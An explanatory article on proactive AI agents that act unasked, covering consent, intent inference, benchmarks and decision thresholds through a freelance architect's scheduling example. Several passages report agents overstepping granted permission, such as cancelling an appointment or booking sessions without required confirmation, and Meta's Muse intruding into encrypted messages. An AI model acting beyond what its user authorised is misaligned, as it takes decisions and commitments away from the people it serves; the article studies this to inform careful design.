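# Consent and oversight for AI agents that act before being asked

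## What it means for an agent to act before being asked

A proactive agent is an AI system that decides on its own to start something its user has not requested. Most AI assistants are reactive, meaning they carry out requests that a person types. A proactive agent instead monitors signals, such as incoming mail, a calendar, a screen or the sensors in a house, and uses them to estimate what the person wants, which is called the inferred intent. Researchers have built systems of this kind since the 1990s, and in September 2026 Meta and OpenAI each launched one for consumers. The new products can send email, fill out forms and make purchases, so a wrong guess can do much more harm than briefly annoying the user.

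### A meeting and a dental appointment

Suppose Ines, a freelance architect, has an assistant that can read and change her email and calendar. On Monday a client, Tom, emails to ask whether they could move Wednesday's meeting to Thursday at three, when Ines has a dental appointment. She is on a building site and has not checked her email, but the assistant has already processed Tom's message.

An agent that can act before being asked has four modes, which the survey *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) labels silent, ask, assist and act.

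Suppose the assistant stays silent. Tom's email remains in the inbox and Ines notices nothing. But the assistant keeps watching, and it can reconsider if she still has not replied by Tuesday evening. Waiting is itself useful, because Ines may deal with the matter herself or a later message may change the situation.

If the agent asks, she sees a message on her phone such as "Tom wants Thursday at three. Would you move the dentist for that?" Here the agent is asking for her preference. It could also ask for authority to act, as in "Shall I answer him?" In either case, it hasn't changed anything yet.

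To assist, the assistant writes a reply offering to see Tom on Friday at three and leaves it in Ines's drafts. She can send, rewrite or delete it.

To act is to change something outside the conversation. The assistant might send the Friday reply to Tom on its own, or it might accept Thursday and cancel the dentist through the clinic's booking page. Both are actions, but their risks differ greatly. An unwanted reply means Ines has to send an awkward second email, while the cancellation may lose her an appointment she has waited six weeks for. Tang and colleagues therefore write an action as a triple, (*m*, *z*, *ℓ*), rather than a single label, where *m* is the mode, *z* is the concrete question, draft or step, and *ℓ* is how the agent delivers it, meaning the channel and any accompanying explanation.

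*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) divides the range differently, into three depths of intervention: prepare, suggest and execute. Suggesting and executing correspond roughly to assisting and acting, but preparing has no close counterpart among the four modes. If an assistant looks up the clinic's other free slots and shows them to nobody, it seems silent to Ines, but it has gone through her data and perhaps visited someone else's website on her behalf. She might welcome a draft reply but dislike this kind of searching, or the reverse.

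People seem to care how far an agent goes, apart from whether it gets the job right. Oh and colleagues gave scenarios to 30 participants, whose trust fell sharply after a single case in which the agent intervened at a depth they did not prefer, even when the outcome was correct. Returning to the preferred depth did not necessarily restore their trust. The study is small, and its participants judged scenarios rather than using an agent day to day, but the result fits the example of Ines, who could agree that Friday was the right answer and still object to the assistant being the one to give it.

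### A definition in four parts

Tang and colleagues define a proactive intervention relative to a task specification, by which they mean whatever the user has currently requested or set up as an automatic rule. The specification may settle everything, state only a vague goal, or be empty, as it is when Tom's email arrives. An action other than silence is then a proactive intervention if it meets four conditions:

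1. The system adds something that the specification does not entail. This can be an opportunity to help, a moment for stepping in, a subgoal, a search for information, or a commitment to do something in the outside world.
2. The system had a real alternative, such as staying silent or doing only what the user had specified.
3. It chose the action on the strength of its beliefs about what the user is after, what the situation is and what would follow.
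4. Its objective includes a benefit that the user endorses, or a benefit to a task that user and system share.

The draft reply to Tom meets all the conditions. So does the cancelled dental appointment, even if Ines is furious about it, because the fourth condition concerns the system's objective and not the result. An agent that interrupted her purely to sell her something would fall outside the definition, but the word "includes" allows for mixed aims. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, says the company is exploring commerce as a source of revenue, though its new agent carries no advertising. An agent that steered Ines to a clinic paying a commission could still meet the fourth condition if finding her a dentist was part of its objective. Outsiders can rarely inspect a system's objective, but they can check whether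 she requested the action and whether the system could have left it alone, and in practice those two tests settle most cases.

Oh and colleagues use a looser definition: anticipatory behavior meant to fill gaps in a user's needs, opportunities or problems without an explicit request. This definition doesn't require that the agent be able to stay silent. A calendar that its manufacturer set to sound an alert ten minutes before every meeting would arguably fit, although the software doesn't decide whether to sound each alert. The stricter definition is more useful for questions of consent because it picks out the cases in which the system made the choice, rather than the user or a fixed rule.

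Neither definition includes permission. Tang and colleagues track it in a separate record that only a verified grant, change or withdrawal can alter, so a confident guess about what Ines would allow never counts as her permission. An intervention can therefore meet all four conditions without her authorization.

Preset automation is one of three ideas that are easy to confuse with proactivity. If Ines sets an alarm for two o'clock on Thursday, her phone initiates the interaction, but she has already chosen the time and the message, so nothing is left to decide.

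Proactivity also differs from autonomy. Autonomy concerns how little a system involves the user while it works, whereas proactivity concerns who decided that there was work to do. If Ines writes, "Move my dental appointment to next week and tell Tom yes," the assistant could spend an hour on the clinic's booking system without consulting her. It would be highly autonomous, but it would be carrying out an explicit request. An assistant that only displays "Thursday at three clashes with the dentist" has acted on its own initiative with almost no autonomy. Tang and colleagues therefore treat the two as independent. They also exclude long-term memory, constant sensing, elaborate planning and the use of outside tools from the definition of proactivity. These make an agent better informed or more powerful, but a system can be proactive without them.

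Mixed-initiative interaction includes any design in which either the person or the system may take the next step. A user may interrupt a system partway through a task, or the system may interrupt the user. Proactive service is the part of this category in which the system takes control without a request. Clarifying questions are a borderline case. A dialog box that always asks "Are you sure?" is following a protocol, but an assistant makes a proactive choice if it compares acting on a vague request with checking first, and checks because the answer would change what it does.

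### Two borderline cases

A reminder that goes off at a time the user set is not proactive. The case is less clear when the user leaves part of the decision to the assistant. Suppose Ines says, "Remind me in time for the dentist," and the assistant picks 2:10 because of roadworks. Tang and colleagues count a trigger time that the request does not entail as a mark of proactivity, but they also exclude the mere choice of implementation details for something the user has requested, so their definition could support either answer. The more sensible reading is that Ines delegated the timing and the assistant is doing as she told it. The assistant would be proactive if it added, on its own initiative, that Tom wants the slot and she might prefer to skip the appointment.

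The assistant might also conclude from Ines's location that she is already on her way, and drop the reminder she requested. The definition doesn't cover this case because it includes only actions other than silence, yet Ines would have good reason to complain if the location was wrong.

The other hard case is an agent that does more than it was instructed to do. Ines writes, "Tell Tom Thursday at three is fine." The assistant tells him, then cancels her dentist appointment because it conflicts with the meeting. Opening the calendar to check the date is a means of doing what she asked, but the cancellation is a separate commitment to another party. Ines could have wanted Tom to get his answer without it, since she may have meant to call the clinic herself and ask for a slot at five. The reply therefore carries out a request, while the cancellation is a proactive intervention.

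If a user writes "Clear my Thursday afternoon" and the agent cancels her dentist appointment, the cancellation follows from her words, even if she had forgotten about the appointment. Whether an agent has acted before being asked therefore depends on what the instruction entails, and ordinary instructions are vague about that. Proactivity is a property of particular actions, so a product sold as a tool that waits for orders can still take initiative whenever it interprets an order broadly. A person who has agreed to the task also hasn't necessarily agreed to everything the agent adds to it.

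### From Lumière to dots

The idea is older than language models. In 1993, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft Research began the Lumière project, which used Bayesian networks, a way of computing probabilities from many uncertain clues, to estimate what help a person needed from their actions in a program like Excel. The Office Assistant, the animated paperclip in Office 97, was a heavily simplified commercial version. It used fairly simple rules to decide when to offer tips and kept no lasting profile of its user, so someone who had typed hundreds of letters got the same offer of help with a letter as a beginner. By the stricter definition above, the paperclip was closer to preset automation than to a proactive agent. Microsoft switched it off by default in 2001 and dropped it from Office 2007.

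Horvitz drew a more careful lesson in 1999 with LookOut, a program that read email in Outlook and offered to add the meetings it found to the calendar, much as Ines's assistant might. LookOut weighed the expected benefit of stepping in against the harm of interrupting by mistake, and current work still starts from that trade-off.

In the 2000s DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded CALO, a large project led by SRI International to build an office assistant that learns. Karen Myers and Neil Yorke-Smith, who worked on CALO, published a study of proactive behavior in such an assistant in 2007. Oh and colleagues take the element of anticipating a user's needs from them, and cite them among those who warned that the harm from useless suggestions and badly timed interruptions can outweigh the benefits of the help.

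Consumer chatbots stayed reactive until September 25, 2025, when OpenAI previewed ChatGPT Pulse. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) says the feature lets ChatGPT "start the conversation." Pulse went first to subscribers of the expensive Pro plan, on mobile phones. Each night it did research based on a user's memory, past chats and feedback, and the next morning it presented the results as a set of cards. Users could also connect Gmail and Google Calendar, which were off by default, and Pulse might then draft a meeting agenda or remind them of an upcoming birthday. Pulse chose what to present but ran on a fixed schedule. Nearly everything it did was assistance in the sense used here, so its errors were mild. OpenAI's example of an error was a tip for a project the user had already finished.

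Meta's Muse, announced on September 8, 2026, is a personal agent that people message in its own app or in WhatsApp. It runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud, with its own browser. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that keeps working after the user closes the app, makes suggestions "unprompted" and acts on details a person mentioned only once. For instance, it can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. Meta has it check with the user before sensitive steps such as sending an email or buying something. By November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) had described internal company posts about unwelcome behavior, including intrusions into encrypted personal messages.

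OpenAI followed on September 29 with dots, which *Introducing dots* calls "always-on agents." A dot is part of ChatGPT and has its own cloud computer. *dots のご紹介* (OpenAI, 2026), the Japanese edition of the announcement, says that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and that its real value is finished work that arrives before the user thinks to ask for it. In *OpenAI’s Dots*, a hands-on report from the first week, Voorhees (2026) found that a new dot could at first use only its own computer and asked permission to use other tools when a task needed them.

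Access to dots widened quickly. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that a dot on a personal account at first required ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100. OpenAI tried dots with some subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan in November and opened them to Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2, when it also expanded availability to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that dots became available by default in eligible company workspaces on November 18 unless an administrator opted out. An employee may therefore encounter a proactive agent at work because no administrator turned it off.

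The uses OpenAI advertises go through several modes in sequence. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and looks up the store's price-match policy, all without saying anything to the user. It then asks for approval and, once the user agrees, starts a refund request. In another, a dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts, which is the same problem Ines has but with more people.

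If Ines's assistant cancels her dentist appointment, she will want to know what she did that counted as agreeing to it, how she was supposed to find out, and how to get the appointment back and keep the assistant from doing the same next month.

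## How an assistant infers what a person wants

Before Ines's assistant can offer Tom another time, it has to infer her intent from signals such as his message, the dental appointment, and her habit of answering clients the same day. A careful system represents intent as a set of probabilities. Tang and colleagues write this belief as *b*ₜ(*s*) = P(*s*ₜ = *s* | *h*ₜ), the probability that the person and their surroundings are in state *s*, given everything recorded up to time *t*. The state includes the person's goals and preferences, how urgently they need help, how busy they are, and how far along they are in their current task.

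### Need, desire, preference and the wish for someone else to act

"What Ines wants" can mean several things, and evidence for one may be poor evidence for another. A need is something her situation calls for, whether or not she has noticed it, such as resolving the clash on Thursday. A passing desire is what she feels like having now and may not want in an hour. A settled preference holds across many occasions, such as a liking for morning meetings. Whether she wants the assistant to be the one to act is a separate question, and an assistant can get it wrong even when it has correctly identified the need, desire or preference.

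In their study of trust, Oh and colleagues used a case about a user's need. A user takes a language class after work and tells the agent on the first day to get confirmation before adding any review session or reminder. On Day 2 the agent proposes a time and waits for approval. On Day 4 the class app announces a unit on asking directions, and the following evening is free. The agent books a 15-minute review session, sets a reminder, and tells the user afterward. The review is useful and doesn't conflict with anything, and the agent's only mistake is adding the entries without getting confirmation.

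Suppose Ines's smart glasses register her standing in front of a pair of headphones for two minutes, and she does want them at that moment. If the assistant orders them, it has correctly inferred a passing desire, but it has also made a decision for her that she might have made differently on the walk home.

Even a settled preference can mislead an assistant. Every March, Ines sends her mother white tulips from the same florist. With five years of receipts, the assistant could get the flowers, the shop and the date right. Ines might still be upset, because the gift was supposed to come from her.

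Past delegation is better evidence of whether a person wants the assistant to act, but only for the kinds of tasks they have delegated. Oh and colleagues give the example of a developer who lets an agent edit test code freely but reviews every change to the application itself. If the developer starts reviewing test edits too after a run of errors, the agent should lower its estimate of how much initiative the developer wants.

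### From signals to a proposal

*Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes inference as a function, *P*ₜ = *f*(*E*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *S*ₜ). The inputs are events (*E*ₜ), such as a new email; the user's activity (*A*ₜ); and the state of the environment (*S*ₜ), such as which web pages are open. The output *P*ₜ is either a proposed task or nothing. In practice, systems produce this output in several steps.

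An assistant first collects signals about what the person is doing. On a desktop computer, these can include keystrokes, mouse movements, clipboard contents and browsing. *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for augmented-reality glasses that uses video, sound, motion and location. Constant filming would drain the battery, so low-power motion and location sensors run all the time and the camera normally takes a frame every 60 seconds. The interval drops to five seconds when the wearer is moving or near a place such as a shop or station. The system can therefore miss events between frames.

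Next, the system has to pick out the moments in the stream when help might be due. Most of the stream contains none, and people switch between tasks. For example, someone may discuss dinner with a friend, read lecture notes, scroll idly, and return to the dinner plans. *PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) handles this by keeping a list of unfinished tasks. At each new screenshot, a model starts a task, resumes an old one, updates the current one, or marks the screen as irrelevant. It also deletes tasks the user seems to have abandoned. Tang and colleagues warn that systems at this stage may miss an opportunity or count the same one twice. In tests on recordings, a system may also use later frames it could not have seen in live use.

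The assistant then estimates whether the person needs help and, separately, whether it can reasonably interrupt. Ines might urgently need to know about the clash while she is driving. Yang and colleagues' glasses check whether the wearer is looking steadily at something by matching visual details across consecutive frames. If the image stays stable, the wearer is probably studying a product rather than walking past it. The system also withholds a suggestion that closely resembles a recent one.

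The last step is the proposal, which has to be specific enough to use. Chai and colleagues want an instruction like "book a table for two" at a named restaurant and time. A system that proposes too early has little evidence of what the user wants. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o-mini offered a quick-start guide to a user who had only opened the programming tool Visual Studio Code. In another, a user who was integrating a payment service searched for a tutorial on authentication, and GPT-4o offered no help on the grounds that the user was making steady progress.

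### What memory adds

Long-term memory can supply settled preferences and routines that the current moment doesn't reveal, such as how Ines feels about Friday meetings, which a screenshot of Tom's email doesn't show. Yang and colleagues' system stores short statements that users write about themselves, such as "I am price-sensitive," and infers others from their spoken feedback. It might record that a user doesn't want schedule reminders at a particular bus stop. When the researchers removed these statements, the system's overall score fell by 15.1%, mainly because it missed needs specific to the individual. But adding more statements about unrelated situations also made its predictions worse, because the relevant ones were harder to pick out in a long prompt. The system therefore retrieves only those that match the current scene.

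Stored facts also go out of date. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated user who planned to call an insurance desk at a set time and later canceled the plan. Two existing memory systems retrieved the plan whenever something related came up and proposed the call too soon. Both kept the plan after the user canceled it, and one proposed the call again. The plan was relevant to the conversation, but that didn't show that the call was due or that the user still intended to make it. The paper's alternative keeps a list of pending intentions, each with its supporting evidence and any condition for acting, and removes an intention once the user withdraws it.

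In their experiments, the effect of a standard memory system, which retrieves related past observations, varied widely between models. On Lu and colleagues' test, adding one cut Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 51.0 to 36.4 out of 100 but raised GPT-4o's from 55.8 to 74.9.

A memory can also be accurate but about the wrong person. If Ines's partner borrows her tablet to look for flights to Lisbon, the assistant may conclude that she is planning a trip. Liu, Zhang and colleagues say in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) that shared devices require a separate activity record for each user. A related mistake is to treat a fact about a group as a fact about a person. In their test, Chai and colleagues expect an assistant that sees a housing search to recommend expensive property to a wealthy user and cheap rentals to a student. That is a sensible first guess, but a student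 may be searching for a parent. Tang and colleagues recommend storing each memory with its source, the system's confidence in it, and how long to keep it. They also recommend giving the user the right to delete it.

### Lu and colleagues' test

Lu and colleagues created ProactiveBench, which researchers have since used widely. They recorded people's computer activity with monitoring software, merged the raw data into coherent segments, and had a language model describe each segment in a sentence, such as one saying the user opened a browser tab and went to Google. The test set contains 233 of these real events from 12 coding and writing sessions. For training, they used GPT-4o to simulate 6,790 more events, including scenes from daily life.

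To find out which proposals people would accept, the researchers had nine language models suggest tasks for each event and kept five of the suggestions. Three annotators, all computer science students, marked each one "accept," "reject" or "reject all," and the majority label was final. "Reject all" meant that nothing in the events implied a task the user might assign, so the assistant should have stayed silent. On a held-out set of 120 entries, the annotators agreed about 92% of the time.

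The researchers then trained a small model on these labels to act as the judge. It reproduced the human verdicts well, with an F1 score of 91.8 on the held-out entries. GPT-4o was much too lenient in the same role. Its verdicts matched the annotators' on every proposal they had accepted, but on none of those made when the user needed no help.

F1 combines precision, the share of proposals that the judge accepts, with recall, the share of needs that the system catches. The formula is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. What Lu and colleagues call the false-alarm rate is the share of proposals that the judge rejects. They reported these results, in percent:

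| Model | Recall | False alarms | All decisions judged correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 27.5 | 62.7 | 52.4 | 31.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 54.6 | 49.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o | 98.1 | 51.9 | 49.8 | 64.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.9 | 61.8 | 39.1 | 55.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 99.1 | 50.2 | 52.9 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0 | 56.0 | 43.6 | 60.7 |
| Qwen2 7B after training | 100.0 | 50.2 | 50.7 | 66.5 |

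Training on the simulated events helped both small models, and the trained Qwen2 had the highest F1 score in the table. Its published rates imply that it made no proposal at only about four events. Claude 3 Sonnet made proposals at fewer than a third of the events and had slightly more of its decisions judged correct, yet its F1 was less than half as high. A system that catches every need but has half its proposals rejected gets an F1 of 66.7, so a model could roughly match the trained Qwen2's score by nearly always offering something.

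GPT-4o's F1 rose to 77.7 when it could suggest up to three tasks at once, because the judge counted the set as a success if it accepted any of them. The user would have to read more suggestions.

### Results in 2026

Not all more recent models make so many proposals. In Bei and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without memory made only about two dozen across the 233 events. It missed 88% of the needs and had an F1 of 17.2, although the judge approved 67% of its decisions. With the list of pending intentions, its F1 rose to 73.8. That version could also use the judge's feedback from each session in the next, so part of the gain may come from learning what the judge approves. Scores also depend a good deal on the setup. GPT-4o without memory scored 55.8 here and 64.6 in the original study.

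Liu and colleagues use a small model, instead of a language model, to decide when an assistant should speak. An assistant that checks its user's activity every 15 seconds makes 240 checks an hour, most of which don't need to lead to a suggestion. The small model represents activity as a graph that links each event to the files, applications, web pages and searches involved, so repeated edits to one file are connected. For each event, it estimates whether the assistant should offer help and which of the linked items matter. A language model writes the suggestion only when the estimate is high enough.

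The graph model took about 11 milliseconds per event on a server and 14 on a laptop, while two language models trained for the same decision took 40 and 79 milliseconds on the server. It also ranked events where help was needed above the others more reliably, scoring 0.74 against 0.67 for the best language model, where 0.5 is chance. Adding it raised F1 for all 14 language models in the study, by 16.7 points on average. A small specialized model can therefore make this decision, at least on desktop activity like that in Lu and colleagues' test. Because it runs on a laptop, the monitoring itself doesn't have to send a person's activity to a company's servers.

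Liu and colleagues also tried the graph design on FingerTip-20K, which tests how well a system predicts what people intend to do on their phones. Its data include users' age, gender and occupation. The researchers say developers should check for unfair differences between groups before a deployed system uses such details.

Chai and colleagues' PIRA-Bench resembles real screen use more closely because it includes distractions. It pairs each of its 100 recordings, which average about 32 screenshots, with three user profiles. The researchers inserted irrelevant frames into every recording and made some recordings entirely aimless. Three people listed the tasks they thought the user would want, and a task counted if at least two of them named it.

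With the irrelevant frames removed, 92% of GPT-5.2's proposals were correct. This fell to 51% when the frames were restored, because the model began proposing tasks based on idle scrolling, though it still found about 84% of the real tasks. Human testers found 90% of the tasks with 99% precision, but took 15 to 20 times as long as the models.

The final score on PIRA-Bench multiplies F1 by a penalty, 1/(1 + ln(1 + *n*)), where *n* is the average number of tasks a system invents per recording that contains none. The best system, built on ByteDance's Seed-1.8, scored 28 out of 100, and the human testers scored 90. The published penalties imply that Seed-1.8 invented about 1.7 tasks per such recording, GPT-5.2 without the task list about eight, and the human testers about one in every 25 such recordings.

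Yang and colleagues studied assistance away from the screen, collecting 92 hours of recordings from 20 volunteers in five cities. The volunteers reviewed their own footage and marked when they would have accepted help and what kind. The periods they marked lasted 2.8 minutes on average. The researchers' system judged the timing up to 27.7% more accurately than five systems they adapted for the task, and made up to 20.5% fewer false detections. It still made some errors. For one volunteer, it correctly inferred an interest in price but compared prices whenever the person browsed products, although the person wanted this only for expensive items such as electronics.

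These tests mostly measure whether a system has found a need and a suitable task. Oh and colleagues' Proactivity-Gym also measures how far the agent should go. It has ten simulated scenarios, each lasting seven to ten days, in which the agent's earlier actions affect later events. In one, a user named Jordan asks, "Is that M27 really £150?" The agent has to work out that Jordan wants a monitor that fits the desk and needs a £10 cable to connect it to a laptop.

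Each scenario has three versions of the user, who have the same needs but delegate differently. One version of Jordan wants to give approval before the agent even saves a purchase plan, another lets the agent save the plan but not buy anything, and the third has authorized the £160 purchase. The right action therefore differs even when the agent's estimate of the need is the same.

Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of nine models and the software that runs them. Claude Opus 5 did best at finding and completing useful work, averaging 65.1 out of 100, but it went as far as the user preferred in only 52.4% of cases. The other models did so in 39% to 51% of cases. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol reason for longer raised its score for useful work from 50.0 to 58.9 but did not comparably improve how well it matched users' preferences about delegation. Across runs, scores for useful work and for matching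 those preferences were only weakly correlated, at 0.34.

### What the scores leave out

Lu and colleagues' test contains few events at which silence is the only right answer. Liu and colleagues examined the annotations and found that about 24% of the events require a proposal and about 51% allow silence, but the annotators rejected every proposal at only about 14%, or roughly 33 events. When Liu and colleagues switched off the part of their system that decides when to speak and ran the language model at every event, average F1 fell by only 3.2 points. Replacing the relevant files and pages with random ones lowered it by 8.6 points. The test is therefore much better at measuring whether an assistant knows what a person is working on than whether it can stay silent when it should.

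Other tests include no cases where the assistant should stay silent. Tang and colleagues note that all 1,000 simulated workplace cases in PROBE contain a problem for the assistant to find. In real use, a person may go hours without needing help, so a system that stayed silent all day could be right nearly all the time. They recommend reporting how often needs occur and how many unwanted interventions a system makes per hour. The second figure can reveal a problem that F1 misses. When Yang and colleagues removed the checks on attention and repetition, their glasses displayed nearly twice as many reminders, but F1 hardly changed.

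The labels are also estimates, mostly made by someone other than the user. Lu and colleagues' annotators read descriptions of another person's activity and judged what that person would accept. ProAgentBench uses a month of computer logs and defines the moment of need as the moment a user opened an AI model, so it omits needs the user never noticed. Yang and colleagues asked the people in the recordings themselves, but only afterward, when an interruption could no longer disrupt what they were doing.

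A judge's approval of a proposal is also not the user's consent to it. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, the agent carries out a proposal once the simulated user accepts it. But an annotator who accepts an offer to schedule a meeting with John has judged only that the offer is useful, not whether the agent may write to John, move another appointment to make room, or do the same next week without asking. The annotator has no authority to allow any of this on the user's behalf.

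Proactivity-Gym separates approval from usefulness. Fixed rules determine whether the simulated user approves a request, a language model only words the reply, and the software checks each action against the recorded decision, so a friendly reply can't grant extra permission. However, when Oh and colleagues asked two language models to rate how much a user would trust each agent, the ratings tracked the quality of the work much more closely than respect for the user's limits. Claude Opus 5 received 4.6 out of 5 for technical competence and 4.7 for being understandable, although it matched how far the user wanted it to go only about half the time. The study's human participants judged such mismatches much more harshly.

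Tang and colleagues compared 13 tests and studies. None followed individual users over a long period, and 11 recorded no outcomes for human users. A high score on these tests can't show that people were better off with the assistant than without it. Tang and colleagues cite work on a system that predicted task failures well but still lowered the overall success rate, because its interventions also disrupted tasks that would otherwise have succeeded.

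## When to act, ask or stay silent

An assistant that has estimated what a person wants still has to decide whether to act on it. The usual method, from decision theory, is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied this method to software that offers unrequested help, and Tang and colleagues extend it to agents built on language models. The method requires a value for outcomes such as a pointless interruption or an email that should not have been sent, and researchers have measured few of these values.

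### The rule in LookOut

LookOut, Horvitz's scheduling program, checked each email as the user opened it in Outlook. A text classifier, trained on about 500 messages relevant to the calendar and 500 irrelevant ones, estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. LookOut could then do nothing, ask whether the user wanted help, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment for the user to edit and save.

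A choice between acting and not acting has four possible outcomes, because the user either has the goal or doesn't, and the system either acts or doesn't. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, *u*. The expected utility of acting is

*p* × *u*(wanted action) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(unwanted action)

Here *p* is the system's estimate, from evidence such as the wording of the email, of how likely the user is to have the goal. The first utility is the value of acting for a user who has it, and the second is the value for a user who doesn't. The formula for not acting has the same form. On a graph against the probability, the two are straight lines, and they cross at the threshold above which the system should act. Solving for that point gives

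threshold = *L* / (*L* + *B*)

where *L* is how much worse off acting leaves a user who doesn't have the goal, and *B* is how much better off it leaves a user who does. If *L* is twice *B*, the system should act only when the probability is above two-thirds.

These utilities depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window bothers users more when they are concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold. A large screen lowers it, because the window covers less of what the user is doing. The threshold also falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm.

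Several of Horvitz's 12 principles for this kind of software bear on consent, though none mentions permission. A system should ask when it is unsure about something important, but consider that the question may be a nuisance. LookOut treated an ignored question as a no. It waited for a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Another principle is to do less when unsure, so if LookOut couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week and left the rest to the user. People should also be able to start or stop the service directly and correct its results.

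Users could run LookOut in a manual mode, where it acted only when they clicked its icon. They could still have it display a red check mark whenever it would have acted in automatic mode, so they could judge its guesses before letting it act on its own.

Even in automatic mode, a mistake by LookOut only left an unwanted window on the screen. The user saved every appointment, so most of what Horvitz calls action would count as assistance among the four modes used here. An agent that writes to Ines's client can do more damage, so applying the same rule leads to a different decision.

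### Ines's meeting in numbers

Suppose Ines's assistant is considering a reply that offers Tom Friday at three, so Ines can keep her dental appointment. Let *p* be the probability that she wants the assistant to send it. This is lower than the probability that she wants Tom to get an answer, because she may prefer to write to him herself.

The following values are invented. Sending the reply is worth +10 if she wants it and −20 if she doesn't. Asking her first is worth +7 if she wants the reply sent, which is the same 10 minus 2 for the interruption and 1 for the delay. If she doesn't want it sent, asking is worth −2. Silence is worth 0 either way. The expected values are then:

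- Act: 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20
- Ask: 7*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 9*p* − 2
- Stay silent: 0

The assistant should stay silent when *p* is below 2/9 (about 0.22), ask when *p* is between 2/9 and 18/21 (about 0.86), and act when *p* is higher. If it could only act or stay silent, it would send the reply whenever *p* was above 0.67. At 0.7, sending is worth 1 and asking is worth 4.3, so an assistant that can't ask does worse for Ines even when it calculates correctly.

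The second threshold depends heavily on how bad a mistake would be. The table keeps all the other values the same and changes only the loss from an unwanted action:

| What the assistant might do | Loss if unwanted | Asking beats silence above | Acting beats asking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Friday at three as provisionally busy in Ines's own calendar | 4 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Send Tom the reply | 20 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
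| Cancel a dental appointment she can't get back | 200 | 0.22 | 0.985 |

Ines can delete the calendar entry in a second, so the assistant may add it even when it thinks she probably doesn't want it. Asking is never the best option when the loss is below about 2.9, because the question is more trouble than the occasional mistake. For the dental appointment, the assistant must be almost certain before it can skip the question.

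The rule gives the assistant more freedom to act alone when the user is busy, which is when she is least able to object. Suppose Ines is presenting a design to a planning committee, which lowers the value of any question by 3. Asking is now worth +4 or −5, so it beats silence only above a probability of 0.56, which seems sensible. But sending an email in the background doesn't interrupt her, so acting now beats asking above 0.71 instead of 0.86. LookOut largely avoided this problem because its actions also interrupted the user by opening a window on the screen.

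Tang and colleagues restrict which options the agent may compare. They exclude any action the user hasn't authorized, whatever its expected benefit. If Ines hasn't authorized messages to clients, the assistant can't consider sending the reply, however high *p* is. They also exclude any action whose chance of causing a severe loss exceeds a small tolerance. If losing the dental appointment counts as severe and the tolerance is 1%, the assistant needs a probability of at least 0.99 before it can cancel, although expected value alone would allow it at 0.985.

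### The value of waiting

Silence is worth 0 in these calculations only if the assistant gets no second chance. Usually it does. Tang and colleagues therefore define the value of silence to include everything the agent could still learn and do later. They write the advantage of intervening as

Δ = max *Q*(*a*) − *Q*(silent)

where *Q*(*a*) is the value of taking step *a* now and making the best choices afterward, and the maximum covers every permitted step other than silence. The agent should intervene only when Δ is positive. It may therefore be right to stay silent even when a question would do more good than harm, because the same question might do better tomorrow.

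Suppose that on Monday the assistant puts *p* at 0.5. Asking now then has an expected value of 2.5. If Ines would rather answer Tom herself, there is an 80% chance that she will have done so by Tuesday evening. If she wants the assistant to do it, she won't have replied. The assistant can wait until then and ask only if Tom still has no answer, which avoids a needless question in 40% of cases. Each needless question would have lowered the value by 2, so waiting raises the expected value by 0.8, to 3.3. If Ines still hasn't replied by Tuesday evening, *p* has risen to 0.83, and asking is still better than acting.

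Waiting can also make the help less useful, for example if Tom gives the Friday slot to someone else. If the delay reduces the help's value to Ines by more than 1.6 in the cases where she did want it, the assistant should ask on Monday after all.

Horvitz studied much shorter delays. He recorded how long people looked at a message before they opened the calendar themselves. This time increased with message length along an S-shaped curve. LookOut used this relationship to delay its offers until the user had probably finished reading. It could also adjust the delay to each user by observing how they handled email.

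An agent can also wait too long to help. *FLUID* (2026), a paper on systems that guide people through tasks, gives each intervention its own time window. The window opens after the user stops speaking or at the first sign of need, and closes when the help would no longer be useful. The researchers found fixed windows inadequate because such windows accept some help that comes too early and reject some that is still useful. They also score timing on a continuous scale, because help can be more useful at some points in a window than at others.

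### The value of a question

A question is useful if the answer might change what the agent does. In the simplest case, Tang and colleagues calculate the question's value by averaging the value of the agent's best choice over all possible answers. They then subtract the value of the agent's best choice without asking and the burden of the question.

With Ines's numbers, asking is worth 2.5 more than the best alternative when *p* is 0.5. The advantage peaks at 4 when *p* is 0.67, where sending the reply and staying silent are equally good. It drops to 1.2 at 0.8 and disappears at 0.86.

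If no answer could change the agent's beliefs, its permission or its later choices, the question takes up the user's time without providing useful information. For example, if Tom has said that Friday at three is the only other time he can manage, asking Ines whether she prefers mornings won't help. The agent then needs to justify the question by some other benefit, such as politeness.

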